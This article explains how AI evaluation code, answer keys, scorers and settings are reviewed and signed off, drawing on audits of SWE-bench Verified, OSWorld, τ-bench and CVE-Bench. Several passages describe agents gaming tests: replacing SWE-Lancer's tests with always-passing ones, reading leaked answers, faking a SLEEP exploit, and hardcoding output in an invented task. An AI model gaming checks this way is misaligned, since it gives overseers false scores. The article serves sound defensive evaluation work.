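# Independent review and sign-off of AI evaluation code and inputs

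## What does an independent reviewer of an AI evaluation check?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system, together with the code that runs the tasks and scores the results. Companies, governments and researchers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. A mistake in an evaluation's code, data or settings can produce a wrong score or an unsafe test. In an independent review, a person, team or program that did not produce the evaluation checks it. Sign-off is a named person's recorded decision that the evaluation may be used or that its result may be released.

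Many evaluations are public benchmarks, which different groups run on different models to compare scores. Older benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers. Newer ones test agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps by running commands, visiting websites or editing files. Agent benchmarks have more parts, and errors in them are common. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 of those 23 runs, the agent had done what the task required but the scoring code rejected the result. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. Because they sampled only recorded failures, they could not estimate how many recorded successes were undeserved.

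### From prompt to published score

ScienceAgentBench is a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as geoscience and psychology. In one task, an agent analyses a file of heart signals. A reviewer can check seven parts of the process between the instruction and the published score.

The prompt is the written instruction, and here it names the file ecg_1000hz.csv. The data are the files, websites or other material the agent works on. The answer key holds the reference answers. In ScienceAgentBench, these come from a reference solution, a program meant to do the analysis correctly. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that the reference solution for this task reads a different file, bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. An agent that follows the prompt therefore has its result compared with an analysis of the wrong file.

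The remaining parts are code and settings. The harness presents the task to the model, runs the model's actions and collects its answer. The scorer marks the answer correct or incorrect. The configuration sets options such as the model version, the token limit (how much text the model may produce) and whether the agent can reach the internet. Internet access matters a great deal for a cyber test that is meant to be sealed. Analysis code then turns the individual task results into the reported percentage.

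Each of these parts has contained errors in at least one benchmark. Dong and colleagues report that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, includes a task about battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, experts reviewed 50 tasks again after an earlier independent review and changed the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. Harness errors often involve material left over from earlier work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, where the harness left the correct answers in the processor's memory and agents could read them.

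Scorers can be too strict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point increase does not measure the effect of the errors alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 17% underestimate to the overly strict grading alone.

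Errors in analysis code are easy to overlook because the underlying results may be sound. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 98% of the time, but in all three only 42% of the time. Both measures are in use, and a program that computes one but labels it as the other misreports the result by 56 points. A reviewer also checks the denominator, which is the number of problems counted in the score. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

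### Coding, input and specification errors

It helps to sort these faults by what went wrong, since that largely decides how a reviewer can find them.

In a coding error, the program does not do what its author intended. For example, another ScienceAgentBench task has the agent save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure in letters and symbols. The scorer searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a correct list fails. In an input error, the program works but someone has given it a wrong prompt, data item, answer or setting, as with the misnamed heart-signal file. In a specification error, the program runs as designed but the design is wrong. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Its scorer counts an unchanged booking as success. Zhu and colleagues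 found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

A reviewer can find the first two ScienceAgentBench faults by reading, but only by reading two parts side by side. The line that searches for "Foscarnet" looks sensible until the reviewer sees the prompt. Both faults had passed multiple rounds of human review. Sometimes the comparison shows a contradiction without showing which side is wrong. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the prompt set a target score for the agent to reach but the scorer required the agent to exceed it, so models that followed the prompt lost marks. Whether this is an input error in the prompt or a coding error in the scorer depends on what the task's author intended.

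Other faults appear only when the evaluation runs. A reviewer can run the reference solution to confirm that the task is solvable and that the scorer accepts a correct result. Zhu and colleagues also advise looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only at hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. Tu and colleagues used AI models as reviewers and compared reading alone with reading plus evidence from runs. One model found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench by reading alone and 11 with the added evidence. Because the gain was one defect, and the same tool had originally found all 12, the result is more an illustration of the benefit than a measurement of it. In their example, a tolerance looks reasonable when read, but a run shows it is too tight when a correct answer arrives in a different order.

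A successful reference run would not have exposed the heart-signal fault, because the reference solution reads its own file and matches its own output. It also does not prove that the scorer will accept a different but equally good solution. Dong and colleagues examined 57 recorded failures on OSWorld and found that its scorers had wrongly rejected the agent's work in eight of them. To find such errors, someone has to read transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did.

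To find specification errors, a reviewer has to know what the evaluation is for, which neither the code nor a run can show. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench, for example, but a reviewer would recognize this as a problem only by knowing that the benchmark is supposed to measure an understanding of ticket rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should write down their purpose and exactly what they want to measure before they choose or run anything. The purpose can also determine whether a setting is an error. Kirgis and colleagues describe a token limit that stops an agent early in a hacking task. The limit makes the score wrong if the evaluation claims to measure how capable the agent is at cyberattacks. If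 the evaluation claims only to measure the agent on that budget, the score is right, but it is uncertain how well it applies to other settings.

Software engineers have older terms for this division, verification and validation. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, defines verification as showing that software corresponds to what was specified, and validation as showing that the system meets its operational goals. An evaluation can match its specification and still not meet its goals.

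### What a wrong answer key does to a score

The effect of an input error is sometimes simple enough to calculate. Take a model that truly answers 90% of the questions correctly, and suppose that 8% of the keys are wrong and reject its correct answers. If the wrong keys fall evenly across the questions, the model keeps credit for 92% of its correct answers:

measured score = 0.90 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.828, or 82.8%

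A perfect model scores 92%. The calculation assumes that a mistaken answer never matches a mistaken key. With four options and random mistakes, such matches add only about 0.3 points.

The effect of wrong answer keys depends heavily on which questions have them. Suppose 8% of the keys are wrong, one model answers every question correctly, and another answers 90% correctly. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, the measured gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 9.2. If they are all on hard questions that the weaker model gets wrong anyway, it still scores 90% while the perfect model scores 92%, so the gap shrinks to 2 points. An uneven spread is plausible because question writers are presumably more likely to get the answers to hard questions wrong.

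Reading the code won't reveal wrong answers in the key, so someone who knows the subject has to check them. A random sample can be enough to show that a problem exists, provided the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. With 8% of the answers wrong, a sample of 20 contains at least one wrong answer about 81% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 98% of the time. Repairing the key requires checking the rest of the answers too.

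### How much the settings matter

Configuration is harder to judge, because two settings can differ without either being wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared how four software libraries present GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The libraries use the same questions and answers but differ in the wording around them. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and one includes only a request for the letter of the answer. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 0.0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

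Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is about 12 of the 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw the same amount of variation when it repeated a single implementation. Scores on agent benchmarks also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. A reviewer who finds an unexpected temperature therefore has reason to ask for repeated runs, but not enough evidence to conclude that the score is wrong.

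Some settings have larger effects. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts an open model also affects results, since some hosts cut answers short or return empty ones. In one case, an intermediary service failed to pass the reasoning effort setting to the host, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A reviewer could not have caught this by reading the configuration file, because the file was correct.

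### Degrees of independence

A reviewer's degree of independence from the author affects what they are likely to notice. Authors who recheck their own work catch slips, but they are not independent. Tu and colleagues attribute many surviving errors to the curse of knowledge, in which people who have built a solution take its unstated choices for granted and leave them out of the instructions. They are likely to miss these omissions when they reread the instructions because they still know what they meant.

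A reviewer from the author's own team has the same manager and deadline as the author. The National Academies chapter calls this the embedded form and says it can "only barely be thought of as independent". Its advantage is that findings reach the author at once. A separate team in the same company, reporting to different managers, has somewhat more freedom, but it shares the company's culture and may overlook the same things. Fully outside reviewers have what the chapter calls technical independence (they form their own view of the problem), managerial independence (they choose what to examine) and financial independence (someone else controls their budget). An outside firm that is paid and directed by the development project's manager has only part of this independence.

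The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further reviewers were removed from the developers, the later their findings arrived. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, points out that outsiders are freer from conflicts of interest than a company's own staff, who can come under pressure to sign off early, but that outsiders often lack the access they need to judge the risks.

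A program can also act as a reviewer. Deadlines and loyalty to the author don't affect it, but an ordinary automated test covers only what somebody thought to write into it. Sharing tools with the author also makes a human reviewer less independent. The National Academies chapter warns that tools shared between developers and reviewers can mask errors, and calls for extra tests of those tools. Likewise, if a reviewer reruns an AI evaluation with the author's harness, a bug in the harness will produce the same wrong score twice. Shared data can also mask errors, even when the code is separate. Epoch AI ran GPQA itself on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers' reported scores closely matched its own. This is good evidence against inflated reporting, but it doesn't show whether the answer key is correct, because both sides used the same one.

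### Reviewing, approving and auditing

A reviewer looks for faults and reports them, while an approver decides whether the evaluation may be used despite whatever the reviewer found, and takes responsibility for that decision. One person may do both jobs, but they are distinct, since an approver can reasonably accept three of the five faults a reviewer lists. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out a procedure used at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Evaluation authors run their own checks and then invite a reviewer from the institute, and the evaluation joins the institute's collection only after review and approval. The international network describes an approval at an earlier stage, which it calls preregistration, in which evaluators review and approve the planned experiments before they start setting up the model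 for testing.

An audit comes later, when an evaluation is already in use and its scores may have circulated for years. The re-examinations by Dong and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues are audits in this sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word more broadly, for an outside examination of a company's systems and practices, so a model can be called "audited" even if no one has checked the code behind its scores.

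Approval also applies only to the version reviewed, so a sign-off given in March does not cover a scorer changed in April. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to number their versions and to record the exact state of the code and all relevant settings with every run. Epoch AI publishes task code that it describes as extremely close to what it ran, and plans to link each result to the exact revision. Without that link, an outsider cannot be sure that the reviewed code produced the score.

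## How are review and sign-off carried out?

Inspect Evals is a public library of AI evaluations hosted by the UK AI Security Institute and written partly by outside contributors. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining more than 70 evaluations there, and the library has since grown to more than 120. Until May 2026, its maintainers asked everyone who submitted a new evaluation to follow a detailed checklist. They no longer accept new evaluation code, but the checklist is still a useful example because it covers the whole process, from the author's own checks to a maintainer's decision.

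### The Inspect Evals checklist

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires each new evaluation to include a summary of its quality, a report on its validity, and an analysis of transcripts for each model tested. The contributor produces all of these documents. The maintainers recommend having an AI coding agent do most of the work, and they encourage contributors to spot-check and correct what it writes.

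For the quality summary, the agent reads the code and compares it with the project's conventions. The checks cover code quality, automated tests, data handling, scoring, documentation and licensing. To check licensing, for example, the agent searches the source files for comments such as "adapted from" and looks for the matching credit. Following Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the agent records where each fault is, which standard the code fails to meet and how to fix it. The summary gives the number of faults and describes the major ones. None of this requires the agent to run the evaluation, so an evaluation could pass these checks and still crash when someone uses it.

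The validity report covers whether the evaluation measures what its author claims. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review* sets out how the agent should check the name, the dataset and the scoring. For example, "compassion" is too broad a name for an evaluation that only tests concern for animals in travel scenarios. An evaluation of "power seeking" that only asks a model questions about power measures its answers rather than its behaviour.

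For the dataset, the agent considers whether a model could both succeed and fail at each task. For example, a model can't succeed at sending an email if it has no email tool, and it can't disobey an instruction not to send Bitcoin if it has no way to send any. For the scoring, the agent considers how closely the scorer's test matches real success. Running a submitted program on test data measures whether it works, while checking only that it compiles is a weak substitute.

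The agent also checks factual claims, such as where the data came from. It grades each problem as high, medium or low severity and gives the evaluation one of four overall ratings. A single serious false claim should normally lead to the worst rating, "Significant Validity Issues", however well the code works. The agent learns the evaluation's purpose from the documentation, so it can find code that doesn't match that purpose, but it has little to compare the code against if the author didn't write the purpose down.

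The contributor also runs the evaluation, on three models from at least two companies where possible, and compares the scores with published ones. To limit the cost, the instructions call for running the full dataset or spending $5 on computing per model, whichever is cheaper, with a minimum of 20 samples (individual tasks or questions). A run of 20 samples can reveal that an evaluation is badly broken, but it can't confirm a published score precisely. If a model's true success rate is 60%, the standard error with 20 samples is about 11 percentage points, so a score of 50% or 70% would not be surprising.

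For the transcript analysis, a program called Inspect Scout searches the records of these runs for correct answers in the wrong format, successes that the model achieved by cheating, refusals on ethical grounds, and failures with outside causes such as network faults. The contributor can add other searches and decide whether a match invalidates a success, a failure or both. If a run has more than 100 samples, the contributor may analyse a random 100 of them. In a large set of transcripts, a random 100 will include at least one example of a fault about 95% of the time if the fault affects 3% of the set, and about 63% of the time if it affects 1%.

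Those figures hold only if the program detects the fault whenever it encounters it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools for inspecting transcripts need evaluation too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare such a tool's findings with human judgements on a representative sample.

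Finally, a human maintainer reads the code, usually within a few days, and may suggest fixes. Once satisfied with its quality and correctness, the maintainer merges the evaluation into the library. The merge acts as the sign-off because it makes the evaluation available to users. The maintainer is the first human reviewer independent of the contributor. The contributor ran the agent and could edit its reports, so the three documents are closer to an assisted self-check than to an independent review.

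### The change to a register in May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the Inspect Evals library stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its maintainers explain in *About the Register* that making every submission pass thorough quality checks caused "unreasonable amounts of friction". Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it, which the maintainers add to a public register. The library's *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the old checklist as "no longer enforced here" but still useful for self-review. The checklist is now part of Generality Labs' template for new evaluations.

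When an evaluation is submitted to the Inspect Evals register, a simple program confirms that the submitted file has the required fields, that the code is public, that the entry isn't a duplicate, and that it points to one exact commit (a saved state of the code with its own identifier). For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code. It checks that each task has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that the code contains no obvious security threat, such as a program that steals passwords. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections but not a failed check by the program. None of these checks covers the answer key, a reference solution or transcripts.

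The register makes it easier to share an evaluation but leaves more of the checking to users. According to *inspect evals*, a page about the project on the funding site Manifund, feedback from 2025 showed that people who didn't trust the library's evaluations were already repeating quality checks themselves. The respondents included six staff of the UK AI Security Institute and two of its US counterpart. The maintainers plan to show more check results beside each entry so that users can choose for themselves. They are also considering minimum standards for entry, without which the check results will help only the users who read them.

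Changes to evaluations already in the library still go through an automated AI review and then a human one. Contributors must personally review and test any AI-written code before they submit it. The README for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* also limits who may submit changes to contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a problem can report it and upload the logs that show it.

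### Checklists that require test runs

The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places more weight on trying to break the evaluation. Version 1, from UIUC's Kang Lab, has 43 items: 20 on whether the scoring is correct, 10 on whether the task can be solved fairly and only by an agent with the relevant skill, and 13 on what the benchmark's developers report. Under the checklist, for instance, developers should supply a program that solves every task and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

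Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. They found faults in the scoring of seven, in the tasks of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. One of the ten, SWE-Lancer, consists of freelance programming jobs. Its developers had put the tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

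They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the contents from how long the database pauses. The scorer checked only for a SLEEP command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in the query, even if it never ran. This fault raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Trial runs also showed that agents kept passing a task in which they had to make the website contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

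These results are good evidence that the checklist can help a reviewer find serious faults. But the people who wrote it also did the reviewing, and reviewers with less experience of benchmark faults might find fewer. The checklist also doesn't assign anyone to approve a benchmark. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies, and readers decide whether the total is good enough.

METR's *Quality Assurance* sets out the review procedure for a programme, now paused, that paid outsiders to contribute tasks for testing AI agents. In most cases, someone other than the author had to try the task first, with the same files, software and restrictions as the agent would have. This tester needed skill in the subject but could know nothing about the solution beyond what was in the prompt. The tester logged the time spent and the progress made, then answered written questions about the task.

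A tester like this is well placed to notice information that the author forgot to include. But the tester is less personally independent of the author, because the author recruited the tester and the two could divide METR's payment as they liked. If a full attempt would take too long, METR accepted a shorter check in which the tester read the instructions, explored the files, described a plan and could receive hints. If the author already had evidence that the task was fair, such as having completed it as homework, METR asked for trial submissions instead. Ideally these included an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and the author confirmed that each received the expected score.

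### What official guidance requires

The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets formal rules for who checks and who approves an analysis. The rules apply to government analysis in general and aren't specific to AI evaluations. They define four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis and accepts the result. The analyst carries out the work and checks it. The assurer reviews those checks, does any further checks that seem necessary and reports errors to the analyst. The approver examines the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold more than one role on a simple project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

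The amount of checking depends on risk, meaning how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Complex work, untried methods and decisions that rest on a single analysis need more checking. Checks range from the analyst's own tests to an external audit, and the heavier checks are done in addition to the lighter ones. If the same rule applied to AI evaluations, one that helps decide whether a model is safe to release would need much more checking than one a team uses to compare draft prompts.

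The Government Analysis Function asks for written records, including an assurance statement that describes the checks and the known limitations. If the team ran out of time for proper checks, it should say so in the statement. The Function also requires an identifiable approver. A committee may fill the role, but one individual remains accountable. The Function expects an analysis to be repeatable but lets the assurer decide whether to repeat it.

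In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It divides the practices into three stages (choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results) and has no separate stage for approval.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its July 2026 guidance. The network says evaluators should record versions and settings, keep full logs, and note which company served the model. They should start with small runs to catch faults cheaply, then give the model several attempts at each question to measure how much its results vary. If they find a fault later, they should document it and decide whether to rerun the affected part. The network doesn't specify who should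 approve the plan at preregistration.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network, its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). To demonstrate these, a company needs written evidence and an evaluation that someone else could rerun. As the network describes it, the requirement concerns the quality of the evaluation, not who approves it.

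### A worked review of a small coding task

The following task is invented, but most of its faults resemble ones reviewers have found in real benchmarks. The agent receives a file, orders.csv, that lists a shop's orders by customer. The prompt is to write a program that prints the names of the three customers who spent the most in total, highest first, one per line. The answer key is Ada, Ben, Cai.

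The reviewer first works out the answer from the prompt and the data, without looking at the solution or the key. Ada spent 70, Ben spent 50, and Cai and Dee spent 40 each. Either Cai or Dee could be third, because the prompt has no rule for ties. A reviewer who had already seen the key might have assumed Cai was the obvious answer and missed the problem. The author adds a sentence to the prompt saying that tied customers go in alphabetical order.

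Next, the reviewer runs the reference solution in a fresh sandbox, and it passes. The reviewer then deletes the sandbox, reruns the solution in a new one and gets the same result, so the pass doesn't depend on anything left over from an earlier run.

The reviewer then submits programs that should fail. One prints only "Dee", and the scorer correctly rejects it. Another is empty, yet it passes, because the scorer fails a program only if it prints a line that isn't in the key.

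The author rewrites the scorer to check that every name in the key appears in the output. The empty program now fails, but the reviewer tries a program that prints all four customers, and it passes because the three correct names are among them. The author then changes the scorer to require an exact match with the key. The reviewer reruns every program, because the last repair fixed one fault and introduced another. This time the reference solution passes and the other three fail.

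The configuration file lists internet access as off. To test this, the reviewer tries to open a web page from inside the sandbox, and the attempt fails as it should. The reviewer also checks the run's log to confirm that the harness used the intended model version and token limit. But when searching the sandbox, the reviewer finds the answer key in a folder the agent can read. The author changes the harness so that it adds the key only after the agent has finished.

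Finally, the reviewer runs a model on the task ten times and reads all ten transcripts. The model passes eight times. In one failure, its program prints each customer's spending beside the name, which the prompt doesn't allow, so the failure is genuine. In the other, the model spends all its time trying to download a software library without internet access. The author wants to test programming, not the ability to work around missing software, and so installs the library in the sandbox.

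In one of the successful runs, the agent read the file, worked out the totals itself and wrote a program that only prints "Ada", "Ben" and "Cai". The program would give the wrong answer for almost any other file. This is a specification error, because the scorer worked as the author designed it, and the reviewer would have missed it by reading only the failures. The author creates a second file of orders that the agent never sees and changes the scorer to run the program on both files. The reviewer then repeats all the runs on the final version, including the ten with the model, because the earlier results came from a different version of the task.

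If this review took one hour per task, a benchmark of 500 tasks would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work. A team can automate part of it fairly easily. Once someone has written the reference solution and the programs that should fail, a computer can rerun them after every change. Reading prompts and transcripts takes more judgement, so a team with limited time might read them only for a random sample of tasks and for any with surprising results.

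### What a sign-off record contains

The sign-off record should allow someone who wasn't involved to work out exactly what the approver accepted and why. For the invented coding task, it could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approver's name and date; approved for comparing basic programming skill, not for safety decisions |
| Exact versions | Task version 1.2.0; commits of the task code and harness; identifiers of both order files and the sandbox software |
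| Settings | Internet off; time limit, token limit and temperature; model version and the company serving it |
| What the reviewer ran | Reference solution: passed in two fresh sandboxes. Empty program, "Dee" only and all four names: failed. One model: ten runs, all transcripts read |
| What nobody checked | Other models; very large order files; customers who share a name |
| Objections | Reviewer asked for five hidden order files. Author added one. Approver accepted this because the task is only for rough comparisons |
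| Approval lapses if | Anyone changes the prompt, data, key, scorer, harness, sandbox or settings, or a new model is tested before someone reads its transcripts |

Exact versions matter most when someone discovers a fault later. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, written after several cyber tests had reached real systems, argues that evaluators should also keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the systems the test was allowed to target, the model's safeguards and the network access the test actually had. An evaluator who finds a faulty configuration months later can then identify the affected runs and notify the affected customers. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* also recommends storing the reason each run ended, which helps a reviewer distinguish a wrong answer from a run that hit its time limit.

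The review record should list what nobody checked, so that readers don't assume too much. If a reviewer read 100 of 2,000 transcripts, "transcripts reviewed" would be misleading without the numbers. For each objection, the record should show whether the author fixed the fault or the approver accepted the risk. The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of who made each decision, when and why they made it, and who signed it off.

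Not every edit should cancel an approval. The Inspect Evals maintainers ask contributors to raise a task's version number if a change could affect its results or how people run it. In the register, pointing an entry to a new commit triggers another review by Claude, but editing its search tags doesn't. A team could use a similar rule to decide which edits need a new sign-off.

An approval can also go out of date even if nobody changes the code. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the websites they relied on had changed. As a result, the benchmark underestimated one agent's success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. If an evaluation depends on live websites or other outside services, the approval record needs an expiry date or a requirement to rerun the reference solutions before each use.

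## Do more reviewers catch more errors?

Since 2024, at least three groups have checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. They used different numbers of reviewers and chose tasks in different ways, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. The benchmark's history still gives an idea of how many errors can remain after a careful review by several people.

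### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers had already fixed the problem and written tests for their fix. An agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair without seeing the tests. The repair must then pass all the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with older tests that check whether the repair has broken anything else.

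The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. One task comes from a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an option called "copy". The test requires the repaired code to display a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion that the agent can't see. An agent that repaired the fault sensibly would almost certainly still fail the test.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own safety assessments, so it had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that they graded each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague to be fair, and again on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A grade of 0 or 1 meant no problem or a minor one, while a 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The developers also estimated how long the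 repair would take and could report any other major fault, such as tests that an agent could easily cheat, in a free-text field.

Before the screening began, OpenAI's engineers carefully graded 50 tasks and turned them into an entrance test. Candidates had to pass it and received detailed feedback along the way. Three developers then graded each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three grades, so a single 2 was enough to remove a task even if the other two developers gave it a 0.

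The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. After counting other faults as well, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To reach 500, it kept as many of the tasks with longer repairs as it could and chose the rest at random. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks, though an easier mix of tasks could explain part of the overall rise.

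### What later reviewers found in the 500 tasks

In a June 2025 report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain inspected by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate held for the rest of the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. They raised the figure to 10% to allow for faults in tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, and settled on a range of 5% to 10%. They meant to be strict, and counted one task as invalid because its description mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes.

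OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asks for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the original developers created for their own fix. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests start.

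In another 26 tasks, the tests covered requirements that the description left out. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems in one batch, and their tests covered all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Broken tasks are bound to be common in such a group, since even a capable model fails a test that rejects correct work. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the auditors' judgements are right, that is a lower bound, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Tests that reject good work should be rarer among those 362, which o3 regularly passed, but tests that accept bad work should be more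 common, because a model can pass them without solving the task.

Models can also pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added it in a later version. Choosing tasks by failure rate will miss a broken task if the models have already seen its solution.

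The larger number of reviewers, six rather than three, may not be the reason the 2026 review found faults that the 2024 review let through, because the reviews differed in other ways. The 2026 reviewers looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a second team checked their findings. The standard may also have changed. A reviewer in 2024 could have noticed one of these faults and graded it 1, which kept the task in. OpenAI published all the 2024 grades, so someone could check how often that happened.

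The first screening may also have been better than the 16% suggests. It discarded about 1,160 tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these were discarded unnecessarily. If only half of them were flawed, the reviewers would have removed 580 flawed tasks and let at least 82 through, a catch rate of up to 88%. So many of the original tasks were faulty that even a good screening could leave many errors in the tasks it approved.

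### How much each extra reviewer adds

A simple model shows why the benefit of extra reviewers shrinks. Suppose a share s of the errors is invisible to every reviewer, because of what they know or what they have in front of them. Each reviewer finds any given visible error with probability p, independently of the others. One reviewer misses a visible error with probability 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Together they find this share of all errors:

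share found = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, of p = 0.5 and s = 0.3. The last column shows how often a sound task would be blocked if every reviewer had a veto and each wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks.

| Reviewers | Errors found | Sound tasks wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 19% |
| 3 | 61% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 47% |

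Going from one reviewer to three raises the share of errors found by 26 percentage points, but going from three to six adds only 8. No number of reviewers can find more than 70% of errors, because the other 30% are invisible to all of them. Halving that invisible share to 15% would help more than doubling the team from three to six, since three reviewers would then find 74%.

The veto discards many sound tasks, as the last column shows. If OpenAI had instead required two of the three reviewers to agree before it discarded a task, it would have lost only 3% of sound tasks under the same assumptions, but the reviewers would have caught only half of the visible errors, compared with 88% under the veto. A benchmark developer with tasks to spare can reasonably choose the veto, while one with 50 tasks that were expensive to produce may prefer to have a second person check each objection.

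The model's weak point is its assumption of independence. The 93 developers never had to discuss a task with one another, but they had all learned to grade from the same 50 examples and the same feedback. Such training should raise p for the faults it covers, and it makes grades easier to compare, but it can also raise s. If the engineers who prepared the examples thought it acceptable for a test to require a particular function name, they would have taught everyone else to accept it.

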